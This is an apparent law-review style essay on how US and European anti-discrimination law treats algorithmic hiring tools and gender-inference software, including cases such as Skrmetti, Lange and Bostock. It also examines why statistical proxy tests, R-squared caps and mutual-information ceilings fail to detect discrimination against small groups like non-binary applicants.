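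Most of these drivers would run into a problem before a court considered the mistake, because Title VII protects employees and Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors. Amanda Goad of the ACLU told the Los Angeles Times that contractors generally have little or no protection under discrimination laws.

Even if a court treated Escobedo as an employee, the law on perceived sex would hardly matter, because this kind of face check only estimates whether two photographs show the same person and does not assign a gender. Uber wrongly treated Escobedo as an impostor. Under the but-for test, he could argue that if he had been male at birth, his old photo would have shown a man and probably matched. Uber would answer that its rule concerns changed faces, and that a driver who had lost a lot of weight might fail too. That defense is stronger than an employer's would be if its software compared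 the sex markers on two documents, because Uber's check has no sex field.

A sex stereotyping claim is also a poor fit, because Uber did not object to Escobedo's beard and would presumably have accepted a newer license that showed it. His best evidence is that he explained he was transgender after the check failed, and Uber still banned him for fraud. If he could show that staff routinely accepted explanations from drivers who had lost weight or grown older, but treated transgender drivers as frauds, he would have an ordinary disparate treatment case.

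### How much harm is enough?

Nora lost pay, Greg lost a job and Escobedo lost access to work, so none would have trouble showing harm. Harm is harder to show if software gets an employee's gender wrong but she keeps her job and salary.

Until recently, many courts would have dismissed such a claim. In 2017, the St. Louis police department moved Sergeant Jatonya Muldrow from its Intelligence Division to a uniformed job and put a man in her place. Her rank and salary stayed the same, but she lost her FBI credentials and an unmarked car. A federal appeals court ruled against her because she had not suffered a "materially significant disadvantage". In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that standard. An employee who challenges a transfer must show some harm to an identifiable term or condition of employment, but the harm need not be significant. "Terms or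 conditions" covers more than economic or tangible matters, according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site.

Sperino (2025), in *When Is Discrimination Harmful?*, argues that the decision could become one of the most important in modern discrimination law because it will force courts to decide when discrimination is harmful. Courts have already found some limits. In a case described in The Employer Handbook's *Title VII Bans Discrimination and Retaliation, Not Stressful Offices or Difficult Bosses*, an appeals court ruled against an employee who complained of race discrimination, holding that an extra safety audit, continued monitoring and workplace stress did not harm any identifiable term or condition of his job.

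Suppose a hospital's personnel software guesses gender from staff photographs and labels Priya, a transgender woman, male. Whether she meets the *Muldrow* standard probably depends on what the hospital does with the label. If the software uses it to assign locker rooms, uniforms or shifts, she can point to a specific condition of her work that is worse for her. That should be enough even if the difference is small.

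If the software only prints "Mr." on her badge, the result is less certain. Priya could argue that wearing a badge is a condition of her job and that hers prompts questions from patients every day. The hospital would compare her distress to the workplace stress that did not count in the audit case. Her claim would be stronger if the badge had a measurable effect. The Los Angeles Times reported that a transgender man in Topeka, Kansas, complained that Uber Eats showed customers his legal name, and that he got lower tips and fewer rides as a result. An employee with similar evidence would easily satisfy *Muldrow*.

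Besides harm, Priya has to show that the hospital treated her worse because of sex. The hospital may say that the software applies the same method to everyone and that "male" is correct under the biological definition of sex. Its defense would be weaker if it corrected the badges of other women whom the software had mislabeled but refused to correct hers.

She could also bring a hostile work environment claim, but she would have to show that the mistreatment was severe or pervasive. A single badge error would fall well short of that standard. Priya's claim would be stronger if she had reported the error and her managers had left it in place for months while colleagues used it to mock her. Hostile work environment claims can still get past the early stages of a lawsuit. *Transgender former EEOC employee may proceed with bias lawsuit, judge says* (Golden, 2026) reports that a judge let one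 go ahead against the EEOC itself in October 2026.

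## When do courts treat a neutral variable as a stand-in for sex or transgender status?

An employer that wanted to avoid hiring women could reject everyone who had ever taken maternity leave, but most judges would recognize that as a proxy for sex. Other variables are harder to judge because an employer or legislature might have an honest reason to use them. In the leading cases, which concern written laws and policies, someone had chosen the variable and a court could ask why, but a trained model may rely on a variable that no one chose.

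### Pregnancy, veterans, pensions and yarmulkes

In *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), the Supreme Court held that California's disability insurance program did not classify workers by sex under the Equal Protection Clause when it excluded certain disabilities resulting from pregnancy. The Court reasoned in a footnote that the program divided people into "pregnant women and nonpregnant persons", and that the second group included women as well as men. Under *Geduldig*, a rule about a condition that only women have is not automatically a sex classification. A plaintiff can still win by showing that the rule is a pretext for discriminating against one sex.

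Massachusetts ranked veterans above everyone else who passed the exam for a state civil service job. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, and Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, kept losing places to men with lower scores. The Supreme Court upheld the preference in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Legislators must have known that it would favor men, but the Constitution forbids such a policy only if they chose it at least partly "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. The preference also disadvantaged many men who were not veterans, so it was unlikely to be a pretext for favoring men. The Court added that an effect with no plausible neutral explanation would itself suggest that the law was not neutral.

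*Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993) is closer to hiring because it concerned a federal statute on age discrimination in employment. The company fired Walter Biggins, who was 62, a few weeks before he would have earned a pension for ten years' service. The Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not in itself age discrimination. Older workers tend to have longer service, but a 35-year-old with ten years at a firm may have served longer than a 60-year-old, so an employer can act on service without considering age. The firing is illegal, however, if the employer uses pension status as a proxy for age, assuming that workers near their pensions are old and firing them for that reason.

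In *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993), abortion clinics sued protesters who blocked their doors. The clinics relied on an 1871 civil rights law that required them to prove the protesters were hostile toward a class of people. The Court held that opposing abortion is not the same as hostility toward women, because people have other reasons for opposing it. But Justice Scalia wrote that a court can presume a law is aimed at a group if it singles out something that mainly that group does and that nobody would have a rational reason to disfavor. His example was a tax on wearing yarmulkes, which he called "a tax on Jews."

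Many Jews never wear a yarmulke, so Scalia's tax would leave Jews in both groups, just as the California program left women in both. The difference is that California could save money by leaving out pregnancy, while it is hard to think of any reason to tax yarmulkes other than to target Jews. In *Anderson v. Crouch* (2026), a case about Medicaid coverage, the Fourth Circuit combined *Feeney* and *Bray* into a two-part test. A court may presume intent only if a law overwhelmingly affects a protected class and there is no logical reason for the distinction other than targeting that class. Otherwise, the plaintiff has to prove discriminatory purpose from the facts.

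### A diagnosis that only transgender people receive

In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the Supreme Court applied *Geduldig* to transgender people. A Tennessee law, SB1, bars doctors from giving a minor puberty blockers or hormones so that the minor can live as "a purported identity inconsistent with the minor's sex", or to treat distress about a mismatch between the minor's sex and identity. Doctors may still prescribe the same drugs to minors for early puberty, congenital defects, disease or injury. Three transgender minors, their parents and a doctor sued. The Court decided that SB1 did not classify by sex in a way that required intermediate scrutiny, and upheld the law six to three on the much easier rational basis test.

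The plaintiffs argued that a boy could get testosterone to look more masculine and a girl could not. Chief Justice Roberts replied that a medical treatment consists of both a drug and the condition it treats, so a transgender boy who takes puberty blockers for gender dysphoria receives a different treatment from a boy who takes them for early puberty. On this view, SB1 sorts patients by age and medical use, since it bars the drugs for dysphoria in all minors but allows them for other conditions, whatever the minor's sex.

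Roberts accepted that a state cannot hide a classification behind abstract wording. A law against marrying "an individual of a different race" would still classify by race, because it would stop a Black woman from marrying a white man whom a white woman could marry. He did not think SB1 hid such a classification. The law mentioned sex, but the Court had never treated a mere mention as enough, and he thought doing so would be especially unwise in medicine, where some treatments are closely tied to sex.

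Roberts concluded that SB1 did not classify by transgender status. Only transgender minors seek these drugs for gender dysphoria, but both transgender and non-transgender minors might seek them for other conditions. As in *Geduldig*, he reasoned, Tennessee had removed a set of diagnoses from the range of treatable conditions without excluding a class of people. The plaintiffs had not argued that SB1 was a pretext, so the Court did not consider whether it resembled the tax on yarmulkes. Justice Alito agreed with the result but did not join this part of the opinion, which had five votes, including that of Justice Gorsuch, who wrote *Bostock*.

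The majority also said that *Bostock* would not have helped the plaintiffs, though it did not decide whether that case's reasoning applies outside Title VII. The majority reasoned that if a transgender boy who wants testosterone had been born male, he still could not get it under SB1, because he would have no qualifying diagnosis.

### What the dissent and the critics answer

Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the majority had changed the wrong fact in its comparison. She gave the example of a mother who tells a doctor that her child is distressed by new facial hair. The table sets out that example and the majority's reply.

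| Patient | Diagnosis | Drugs under SB1 |
|---|---|---|
| Born female, distressed by facial hair | Hirsutism (male-pattern hair growth) | Allowed |
| Born male, distressed by facial hair | Gender dysphoria | Banned |
| Born male, starting puberty too early | Precocious puberty | Allowed |

Sotomayor compared the first two rows, where the complaint and the drugs are the same and the patient's sex determines who gets the drugs. Roberts pointed to the third row. He wrote that changing a gay man's sex automatically makes him a straight woman, but changing this girl's sex need not turn hirsutism into gender dysphoria, since the new diagnosis might be early puberty. Sotomayor's argument seems stronger, because Roberts's comparison changes the patient's complaint as well as the patient's sex.

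She objected more broadly that a lawyer can rewrite nearly any discriminatory law in neutral terms. A ban on attending services "inconsistent with" a child's religion applies to every child, but it would let a Jewish child attend synagogue and not church. The majority agreed that such a law might need stricter review but said that a rule about drugs for particular medical uses does not. She also denied that *Geduldig* applied. Most women are not pregnant at any given time, whereas every transgender person, by definition, identifies in a way that SB1 describes as inconsistent with their sex. That answer is good if the relevant group is people with such an identity, but weaker if it is people with a diagnosis, because only some transgender people have gender dysphoria.

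*Skrmetti Beyond Scrutiny*, a Harvard Law Review comment by a Columbia law professor, criticizes how the Court treated dysphoria as a proxy for transgender identity. It argues that the Court treated the two as so closely tied that the law seemed to concern something other than sex, but not closely enough for the law to classify by transgender status. The comment describes the result as "double deference" because the Court accepted the state's account of its law as medical and then, for that reason, reviewed the law under its most lenient standard. It also points out that SB1 defines sex and uses that definition to decide who gets care.

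How far the decision extends depends partly on a footnote. Sotomayor had warned that under the majority's logic, a law denying health insurance to everyone who has ever menstruated, or may someday, would be neutral, since not all women menstruate. The majority replied that neither *Geduldig* nor *Skrmetti* applied to such a law, which would regulate "a class of persons identified on the basis of a specified characteristic", whereas SB1 and the California program regulated treatments or conditions. That distinction may matter for hiring models, which score people rather than treatments.

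### Health plans in North Carolina, West Virginia and Georgia

Before *Skrmetti*, one federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, had accepted the proxy argument. North Carolina's health plan, which covers more than 740,000 public employees, retirees and family members, excluded treatment connected with "sex changes or modifications." West Virginia's Medicaid program paid for mastectomies to treat cancer but not gender dysphoria. In *Kadel v. Folwell* (2024), the court held that both exclusions discriminated on the basis of sex and gender identity. According to Carolina Journal's *Appeals court splits 8-6 in rejecting NC health plan's transgender coverage rules*, the majority reasoned that excluding treatments for dysphoria excluded transgender people "by proxy." The Washington Blade (2024) reports that the majority called dysphoria "virtually indistinguishable" from transgender status and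 warned that too strict a view of proxies could produce absurd results if legislators wrote "XX chromosomes" and "XY chromosomes" instead of women and men.

The Supreme Court vacated that ruling fourteen months later, on June 30, 2025, and told the appeals court to reconsider it in light of *Skrmetti*. In September, the Fourth Circuit vacated the trial court's judgment in the North Carolina case in a brief order and sent the case back for reconsideration (*Kadel v. Folwell*, 2025). The North Carolina State Treasurer (2025) announced that the exclusion, which dates from the 1990s, was back in effect.

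West Virginia won in *Anderson*. Judge Richardson, who had dissented in *Kadel*, wrote for a three-judge panel that *Skrmetti* defeated the constitutional claim. Gay City News' *Federal appeals court rules West Virginia Medicaid coverage exclusion of 'sex-change' surgery* notes that the plaintiffs were adults, so the court had declined to limit *Skrmetti* to the care of children. The panel rejected the statutory claim under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act for the same reason.

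Anna Lange, a transgender woman and sheriff's deputy in Houston County, Georgia, asked the county's health plan to pay for genital surgery. The plan covered her hormones and psychologist visits but excluded services for "a sex change". She sued under Title VII, which bans sex discrimination in employment, and won in the trial court. The Eleventh Circuit reversed that judgment by eight votes to five in *Lange v. Houston County* (2025). A Harvard Law Review note on the case, *Lange v. Houston County* (2026), observes that both sides claimed to apply the test from *Bostock*.

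The majority reasoned that the result would have been the same if Lange's sex were different, because a deputy born female who wanted a female-to-male operation would also have had to pay for it. The plan would cover the individual procedures after cancer or a car accident, but for any employee, transgender or not. The majority also denied that the exclusion penalized Lange for transitioning, because the plan did not "impose a surcharge on employees who have undergone a sex change" and only withheld a benefit that no other employee got.

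*Lange* decided only that the plan did not discriminate on its face. The trial judge had found a genuine dispute about why the county adopted the exclusion, and the appeals court did not address that question. A4TE, a transgender rights group, took the ruling to mean that Lange must now go to trial to prove discrimination. However, one judge who voted against her thought that the record showed discriminatory reasons but that the decision left her with no remedy for disparate treatment.

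### Does a constitutional ruling decide a Title VII case?

Constitutional rulings do not automatically govern statutes, and the judges in *Lange* disagreed about how much of *Skrmetti* applies to Title VII. One concurring judge agreed that *Skrmetti* settled the case but insisted that constitutional and statutory law remain separate. The Equal Protection Clause lets a government justify a sex classification, whereas Title VII works like a "toggle", so an employer who discriminates because of sex has generally broken the law. In this judge's view, *Skrmetti* mattered only because the Supreme Court had explained how *Bostock* works.

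The judge who regretted the result thought that *Skrmetti* had indirectly brought *Geduldig* into Title VII. Congress had tried to keep it out. In 1976 the Supreme Court applied *Geduldig*'s reasoning to Title VII in *General Electric Co. v. Gilbert*, and two years later Congress amended the act to cover pregnancy. In 1983 the Court read that amendment as rejecting "both the holding and the reasoning" of *Gilbert*. The amendment can be read narrowly, since it mentions pregnancy, childbirth and related medical conditions, but not gender dysphoria. Even so, an employer should not be able to win a Title VII case just by showing that its rule did not affect some women or some transgender people. Ida Phillips won in the Supreme Court even though Martin Marietta hired many women without young children.

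*Lange* binds trial judges in Title VII cases in Georgia, Florida and Alabama, the three states under the Eleventh Circuit. Elsewhere an employer can cite it, but a judge may find the five dissenters more persuasive. Private employers cannot rely on *Skrmetti*'s lenient standard of review, because Title VII has no rational basis test.

### Hormones, first names and a volunteer group

The hospital chain from earlier examples is hiring a billing clerk and scores each qualified applicant at 70. Suppose it buys applicants' prescription data (which may well break other laws), and its model subtracts 20 points for certain records. Of 10,000 applicants, 300 take hormones for menopause or another condition unrelated to gender identity, and 40 take them because they are transgender.

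| Record that costs 20 points | Who loses points | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Any hormone prescription | 340 people, of whom 40 are transgender | *Feeney* |
| Estrogen, if recorded sex is male | Mostly transgender women | *Bostock* |
| A diagnosis of gender dysphoria | Transgender people only | *Skrmetti*, up to a point |

The broadest rule is the hardest to challenge as a proxy for transgender status, because 88% of the people it hurts are not transgender. Women treated for menopause might have a better claim. The second rule uses recorded sex openly. If a transgender woman's recorded sex were female, the same prescription would not count against her, so a court would have little need for the law of proxies.

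The hospital would defend the third rule with *Skrmetti*, but the defense is weaker than it looks. Tess, a transgender woman, loses 20 points for her diagnosis. If she had been born female and lived as the same woman, she would have no gender dysphoria and would score 70. In *Skrmetti*, changing the boy's sex would not have helped him, because he would still have needed some other diagnosis to get testosterone, whereas nobody needs a diagnosis to get a billing job. The hospital could answer that a person born female who had dysphoria would also lose points, but that holds the diagnosis constant, just as the employers in *Bostock* wanted to hold sexual orientation constant. The rule also resembles the surcharge that the *Lange* majority distinguished from Houston County's plan.

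A changed first name is more ambiguous. Immigrants, adopted people and religious converts also change their first names, and an employer that checks criminal records has an obvious reason to want former names. A court applying the two-part test from *Anderson* would therefore not presume an intent to exclude transgender people. It might reach a different conclusion if the model ignored a change from Robert to James but penalized one from Robert to Rachel. A background check needs the former name equally in both cases, so the extra penalty would not help the employer find records.

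Membership in an LGBTQ group seems most like the yarmulke. Many gay people never join one, and some members are straight, like Greg, whom the hospital's software flagged as gay for volunteering, but the same kind of mismatch would not save a tax on yarmulkes. If a manager had decided to deduct 20 points from an applicant's score for a billing job because of such a membership, it would be hard to name an innocent reason. The manager might say that the hospital dislikes activism of any kind. Greg's lawyer would then ask how many points applicants lose for belonging to a gun rights or anti-abortion group. If they lose none, the lawyer could argue, based on *Hazen Paper*, that the hospital assumed members were gay and used membership to find them.

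### When nobody chose the proxy

Amazon's abandoned résumé tool is the best-known example of a proxy that a model learned by itself. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon began building the tool in 2014 and trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Although the data had no gender column, the tool lowered the scores of résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and of graduates from two women's colleges. Engineers made it ignore those terms but could not be sure it wouldn't learn other proxies for sex, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, and no court ruled on it.

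Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women applied to a firm, and its recruiters called back 30% of the men and 20% of the women. The word "women's" appeared on 100 of the women's résumés and none of the men's. Recruiters called back 20% of the applicants whose résumés had the word and about 25% of the rest (480 of 1,900). A model trained on these records to predict callbacks will give résumés with the word lower scores, because doing so makes its predictions more accurate.

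If an Amazon manager had written that penalty by hand, the case would be easy under *Bray*. The penalty affects hardly anyone but women, and being captain of a women's chess club is no reason to reject a programmer. But *Bray* allows a court to presume intent because it can think of no other explanation for the rule. A learned penalty has another explanation, which the developers can prove with the training records. *Feeney* and *Hazen Paper* do not help the applicant much more, because nobody adopted the penalty "because of" its effect on women and no employer assumed that the word identified them. A learned proxy can therefore do the same harm as a chosen one and still fall outside disparate treatment, which leaves the applicant with a disparate impact claim.

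The legal position should change once the employer knows about the penalty. Amazon's engineers found the penalty and tried to remove it. If Amazon had knowingly used the tool anyway, it seems that it would have had only a weak argument under *Feeney* that it did so in spite of the penalty. Massachusetts wanted to reward military service, and it would have had the same reason to do so if half its veterans had been women. A penalty for the word "women's" has no purpose beyond repeating what past recruiters did. An employer that discovers it and keeps it has arguably adopted it as a rule, though courts have yet to settle the point. Knowingly keeping a penalty for career gaps would be easier to defend, because an employer might honestly think that recent experience matters.

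An employer could also try to pass off a chosen proxy as a learned one. If the hospital's managers know that one former recruiter turned away every applicant who seemed gay, they could train the model on that recruiter's decisions so that it learns a rule about LGBTQ groups that nobody had to write. *Feeney*'s question about purpose applies equally to that choice of training data. The evidence would be in emails and design documents, which an applicant usually sees only if the lawsuit lasts until a judge orders the employer to hand them over.

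Removing the obvious words, as Amazon did, makes a learned proxy harder to challenge but not necessarily weaker. "Women's" points so plainly to one sex that a judge can see the problem without a statistician. "Executed", a word that Amazon's tool favored, is only somewhat more common on men's résumés than on women's. Many such words together can still reveal an applicant's sex, as they did in Parasurama and Sedoc's stripped résumés, but no single one is as closely tied to one sex as the yarmulke is to Jews.

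## Can a statistical test identify a proxy for a small group?

Courts have no general definition of a proxy, and a judge's intuition is of little use when a model combines hundreds of weakly gendered words. Several scholars have proposed definitions, and some have proposed numerical tests that an employer or regulator could run on a model. Their numerical examples mainly involve large groups, such as women or Black applicants. Non-binary people might be 1% of a company's applicants, and some of the tests give very different results for a group that small.

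### Useful because of whom it picks out

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, treat proxy discrimination as one kind of disparate impact. A neutral practice qualifies only if it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because of that harm. A firm can therefore discriminate by proxy without knowing it.

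Prince and Schwarcz's main example is a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns to give African Americans better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. The higher price harms Black customers and people with the variants, but Prince and Schwarcz see proxy discrimination only against people with the variants. Membership predicts insurance claims because people with a family history of these cancers tend to join, and its link with race adds nothing to the prediction.

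To apply this definition, an analyst can add the protected trait to the model and see whether the suspect variable still helps to predict the outcome. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, imagines a bank that predicts loan defaults perfectly from two facts: whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint accounts they hold. When a statistician adds marital status, the two facts no longer help, because they predicted default only by revealing who was divorced. But if a career gap predicts job performance just as well after the analyst adds each applicant's sex to the model, it is not a proxy for sex in this sense, even though penalizing gaps hurts women more than men.

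The same reasoning explains why deleting variables fails. If sex helps predict the target, a model trained without it will rely on other data that carry the same information, and removing the obvious proxies only makes the model rely on less obvious ones. In another of Prince and Schwarcz's examples, height matters for a job but the employer has no record of it. The model may then use applicants' Netflix viewing habits, which help predict sex and therefore height. If the employer deletes the viewing habits, the model might just use shopping records instead. Adding each applicant's height would work better, because inferring sex would no longer improve its predictions.

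All this assumes that the protected trait predicts the target. Being gay presumably has no effect on how well someone processes hospital bills, so identifying gay applicants would not improve the predictions of a model trained on accurate records of billing work. It would improve the predictions of a model trained on past callbacks if the recruiters had turned gay people away. Even then, identifying 1% of applicants improves overall accuracy only slightly, so a simple model might never learn the proxy.

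The check can also miss a proxy. Suppose recruiters did not know anyone's orientation, but called back 10% of applicants whose résumés mentioned an LGBT group and 25% of everyone else. Greg, the straight volunteer, would do as badly as a gay volunteer, while a gay applicant who left the group off the résumé would do as well as a straight applicant who didn't mention one. If an analyst added actual orientation to the model, mentioning the group would remain just as predictive, because the recruiters were reacting to the orientation they assumed. To detect the proxy, the analyst would need a record of those assumptions, which employers don't keep.

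Prince and Schwarcz doubt that ordinary disparate impact law can deal with proxies that a model finds on its own. By definition, such a proxy helps predict something the firm may legitimately want to know, so the firm can usually show business necessity. The plaintiff then has to find a less discriminatory model that works as well.

### The model with the least proxy power

Fagan tries to turn that search for an alternative into a calculation. Under this proposal, if several models achieve an employer's goal equally well, the employer would have to use the one with the least total "proxy power", roughly how much of the outcome a protected trait explains indirectly through the model's other variables. Suppose a firm is hiring 100 people. A model that considers college major recommends 60 men and 40 women and predicts that they will add $20 million to annual profit. Without college major, the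 model recommends 50 men and 50 women and predicts the same profit. The firm would then have to drop college major because it has no business need for it.

For close cases, Fagan suggests a cap, for example an R-squared of 5%. R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a variable accounts for. Fagan would also come close to banning any variable that is a perfect or nearly perfect substitute for a protected trait, if other variables could serve the same purpose.

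A cap on R-squared protects large groups much better than small ones. Suppose applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points for reasons unrelated to gender, and the model then subtracts 20 points from every member of one group. If the group makes up a share *n* of the applicants, membership explains this much of the variation:

R² = 400 × *n*(1 − *n*) ÷ [400 × *n*(1 − *n*) + 225]

The result is 31% for women, who make up half the applicants, and 1.7% for non-binary people, who make up 1%. Each person in either group loses the same 20 points, but only the result for women exceeds the 5% cap.

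One of Fagan's ways of measuring proxy power has a different flaw. The analyst records a model's R-squared, adds the protected trait and counts the increase as proxy power. In the bank example, last names and joint accounts already explain every default, so adding marital status does not increase R-squared, and two perfect proxies would score zero. Fagan warns that this measure can mislead and needs careful analysis, and the near-ban on perfect substitutes might cover such a case. But an analyst who relied on the increase alone would prefer the model whose inputs most completely substituted for marital status.

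When a change helps one group and hurts another, Fagan suggests minimizing average proxy power, perhaps weighted by the number of applicants with each trait. With that weighting, a small benefit to women would usually outweigh a large loss to non-binary applicants.

### Capacity and use

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "proxy capacity" from "proxy use", which a single score can conflate. Proxy capacity is how well someone could infer the protected trait from a variable. Proxy use is whether the variable affects the model's output in a way that leaves members of the group worse off. A first name usually has proxy capacity for gender, but there is no proxy use if a hiring model stores names and they don't affect its output.

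To test whether an algorithm uses a variable, an auditor changes the variable and checks whether the score changes. This is fairly easy for the word "women's" on a résumé but much harder for writing style, because nobody can produce two résumés that are identical except for how feminine they sound.

Weerts and colleagues developed the distinction for European law, where direct discrimination, the rough counterpart of disparate treatment, does not require intent and employers generally cannot justify it. European courts extend it to criteria that are "inextricably linked" to a protected trait. British judges look for an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion hurts must have the trait, though it need not hurt everyone who has it. In their classic case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so men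 aged 60 to 64 had to pay while women of the same age did not. The rule was discriminatory because only men lost by it, though men of other ages did not. The EU's Court of Justice is less strict. In 2021 it held that a workplace ban on large religious, political or philosophical signs could be direct discrimination, even though the ban also affects people who wear such signs for political reasons.

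The British test suits small groups because it does not depend on their size. A model that penalizes a diagnosis of gender dysphoria hurts only transgender people, even if few of them apply and many have no diagnosis. The Massachusetts preference for veterans would not meet the test because it also hurt men who had not served. An American plaintiff could not rely on the test directly, because disparate treatment in the United States requires intent or an explicit classification. The nearest American idea is Justice Gorsuch's statement in *Bostock* that being gay or transgender is "inextricably bound up with sex."

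### Measuring a proxy in bits

Swisher proposed a more mechanical test in September 2026. Lawmakers would set a ceiling on the mutual information between a system's output and any protected trait. A system above the ceiling would be presumed discriminatory, and the company using it would have to justify it.

Mutual information measures how much learning one fact reduces uncertainty about another. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If half of a firm's applicants are women and half are men, there is one bit of uncertainty about an applicant's sex. The formula is:

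I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log₂ [p(x,y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is the share of people who have both trait x and feature y, and p(x) × p(y) is what that share would be if the two were unrelated. The sum covers every combination of x and y and is zero if there is no relationship.

Suppose 70% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants list a certain hobby, and there are equal numbers of men and women. Each of the four combinations would contain 25% of the applicants if hobby and sex were unrelated. The actual shares are 35%, 15%, 15% and 35%, so:

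I = 2 × 0.35 × log₂(0.35 ÷ 0.25) + 2 × 0.15 × log₂(0.15 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 0.119 bits

Now suppose 1% of applicants are non-binary, and a marker somewhere in the data appears for all of them and for nobody else. Two combinations are empty and add nothing, so:

I = 0.01 × log₂(0.01 ÷ 0.0001) + 0.99 × log₂(0.99 ÷ 0.9801) ≈ 0.081 bits

Swisher's illustrative ceiling is 0.1 bits. The hobby exceeds it, although guessing sex from the hobby would be wrong 30% of the time. The marker is never wrong but stays below the ceiling, because guessing that no applicant was non-binary would already be right 99% of the time, which leaves little uncertainty to remove. Statisticians call the total uncertainty about a trait its entropy, and no variable can carry more information about the trait than that. For any group smaller than about 1.3% of applicants, the entropy of membership is under 0.1 bits, so a ceiling of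 0.1 bits could never detect a proxy for it.

Dividing the mutual information by the trait's own entropy reverses the ranking:

| Variable | Mutual information | Share of the trait's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Hobby listed by 70% of men and 30% of women | 0.119 bits | 12% |
| Marker that every member of a 1% group has, and nobody else | 0.081 bits | 100% |
| Marker that half of a 1% group has, and nobody else | 0.035 bits | 44% |

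Swisher suggests this division in a footnote, with a ceiling of 10%, which all three variables would exceed. But the essay's main text presents 0.1 bits and 10% as alternatives, and they are equivalent in its example, where a model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The mutual information there is 0.278 bits, and because the two groups are the same size, race has exactly one bit of entropy, so dividing by it changes nothing. A 1% group has only about 0.08 bits of entropy, so a 10% ceiling is about 0.008 bits, roughly a twelfth of 0.1. A legislature that chose the ceiling in bits because it looked simpler would exclude non-binary people from the test, since no variable could reach 0.1 bits for a group that small.

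### When the output is only yes or no

The division does not fully solve the problem, because Swisher's test uses a system's output and not its inputs. This helps plaintiffs, who would not have to find the one responsible variable among hundreds. But most hiring systems reject most applicants, so a rejection reveals little about any small group.

| What the system does | Mutual information | Share of the trait's entropy |
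|---|---|---|
| Selects 20% of men and no women | 0.108 bits | 11% |
| Selects 20% of other applicants and no non-binary people | 0.003 bits | 4% |
| Selects 50% of other applicants and no non-binary people | 0.010 bits | 12% |

The middle row could describe the hospital chain whose recruiters see only the top fifth of applicants. If 10,000 people apply, 100 of them non-binary, and the system selects a fifth of the others but no non-binary applicants, it rejects 8,020 people. Knowing that someone was rejected raises the chance that they are non-binary only from 1% to about 1.2%, so the chain could reject every non-binary applicant and still pass both versions of the test. If it selected half of the other applicants instead, it would fail the 10% version, even though it would exclude the same number of non-binary people. Comparing the original selection rates, 20% for other applicants and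 zero for non-binary applicants, would show the problem.

Swisher's test would work better on the scores than on the final decisions. If the model gives every applicant 70 points and subtracts 20 only from non-binary people, a score of 50 identifies them perfectly, and the divided measure is 100%. In a real model, though, applicants would lose points for many reasons, so their scores would overlap.

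Weerts and colleagues identify a related weakness in measures that combine every category of a variable. They examined data on 48,842 people from the 1994 U.S. census, including each person's relationship to the head of the household. All but one of the 19,716 husbands were men, and all but three of the 2,331 wives were women. But knowing that someone is recorded as a child of the household reveals little about their sex. The mutual information between relationship and sex, across all categories, is therefore only about 0.39 bits (0.271 in the units they use), or 43% of the entropy of sex.

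They recommend looking at categories and subgroups separately, which would reveal a perfect marker of non-binary applicants no matter how few there were. But a search through enough small groups will turn up some matches by chance. All 23 people from Laos in the census data belong to one racial category, for example, and Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept a link based on so few people.

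For small groups, their two-step approach seems more promising than a single ceiling. An auditor could use the divided measure or a simple table to look for variables that reveal membership in the group, then change those variables to see whether scores fall. The auditor would have to do some of the searching through inputs that Swisher hoped to avoid, and the approach would be difficult to apply to a proxy made up of hundreds of words.

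### Who decides what the trait is?

Every test so far compares a variable with a column that records the protected trait, so someone has to decide what goes in that column. In *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, Gamal (2026) argues that this decision is a serious problem for race. Courts have never settled what makes a variable a racial proxy and tend to treat the answer as obvious. Programmers now make the same judgment by intuition and build it into software. Gamal considers this judgment political and moral, and thinks no purely technical method can settle it.

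Gamal criticizes a statistical method that some economists and legal scholars favor. The developer trains a model with race included, so that other variables don't absorb its effect. When the model scores real applicants, it assigns everyone the same average value for race. This is supposed to remove the influence of both race and its proxies, but it assumes that race exists separately from them. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* points out that American officials used many of these "proxies" to decide what race a person was. Nineteenth-century courts looked at hair texture and the shape of a person's nose. Census takers classified people of mixed Native American and white ancestry partly by whether they lived among white people. A person's neighborhood therefore helped determine which race the government recorded, rather than only being evidence of it.

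The strength of this objection for gender depends on which trait the column records. It is weakest for sex recorded at birth. Medical staff don't base that record on career gaps or chess clubs, so an analyst can measure how strongly these factors correlate with recorded sex without circularity.

Gender identity is a harder case. Under the National Academies' definitions, a woman can be transgender without having changed her name or taken hormones, so a name change or hormone use is evidence of her identity, not part of it. But people learn what "man" and "woman" mean from cultural expectations about clothes, names and jobs, and Gamal could fairly reply that self-identification draws on the same expectations a model learns.

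The objection is strongest for perceived gender, which many face classifiers try to predict. Eyeshadow may be one of the reasons a stranger sees someone as a woman, rather than just a correlate of being seen that way. An employer who removed everything that affects perceived gender would have removed perceived gender itself. Sexual orientation raises a similar difficulty. If its definition includes behavior, as the National Academies' does, a man's marriage to another man is part of what the sexual orientation column is supposed to record.

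The number of categories in the column can determine the test's result. Suppose the marker appears for every non-binary applicant and nobody else. Suppose also that 49.5% of applicants are men, 49.5% are women and 1% are non-binary, and that doctors recorded half of the non-binary applicants as female at birth.

| What the column records | Share of the trait's entropy that the marker carries |
|---|---|
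| Non-binary or not | 100% |
| Man, woman or non-binary | 7.5% |
| Sex recorded at birth, male or female | 0% |

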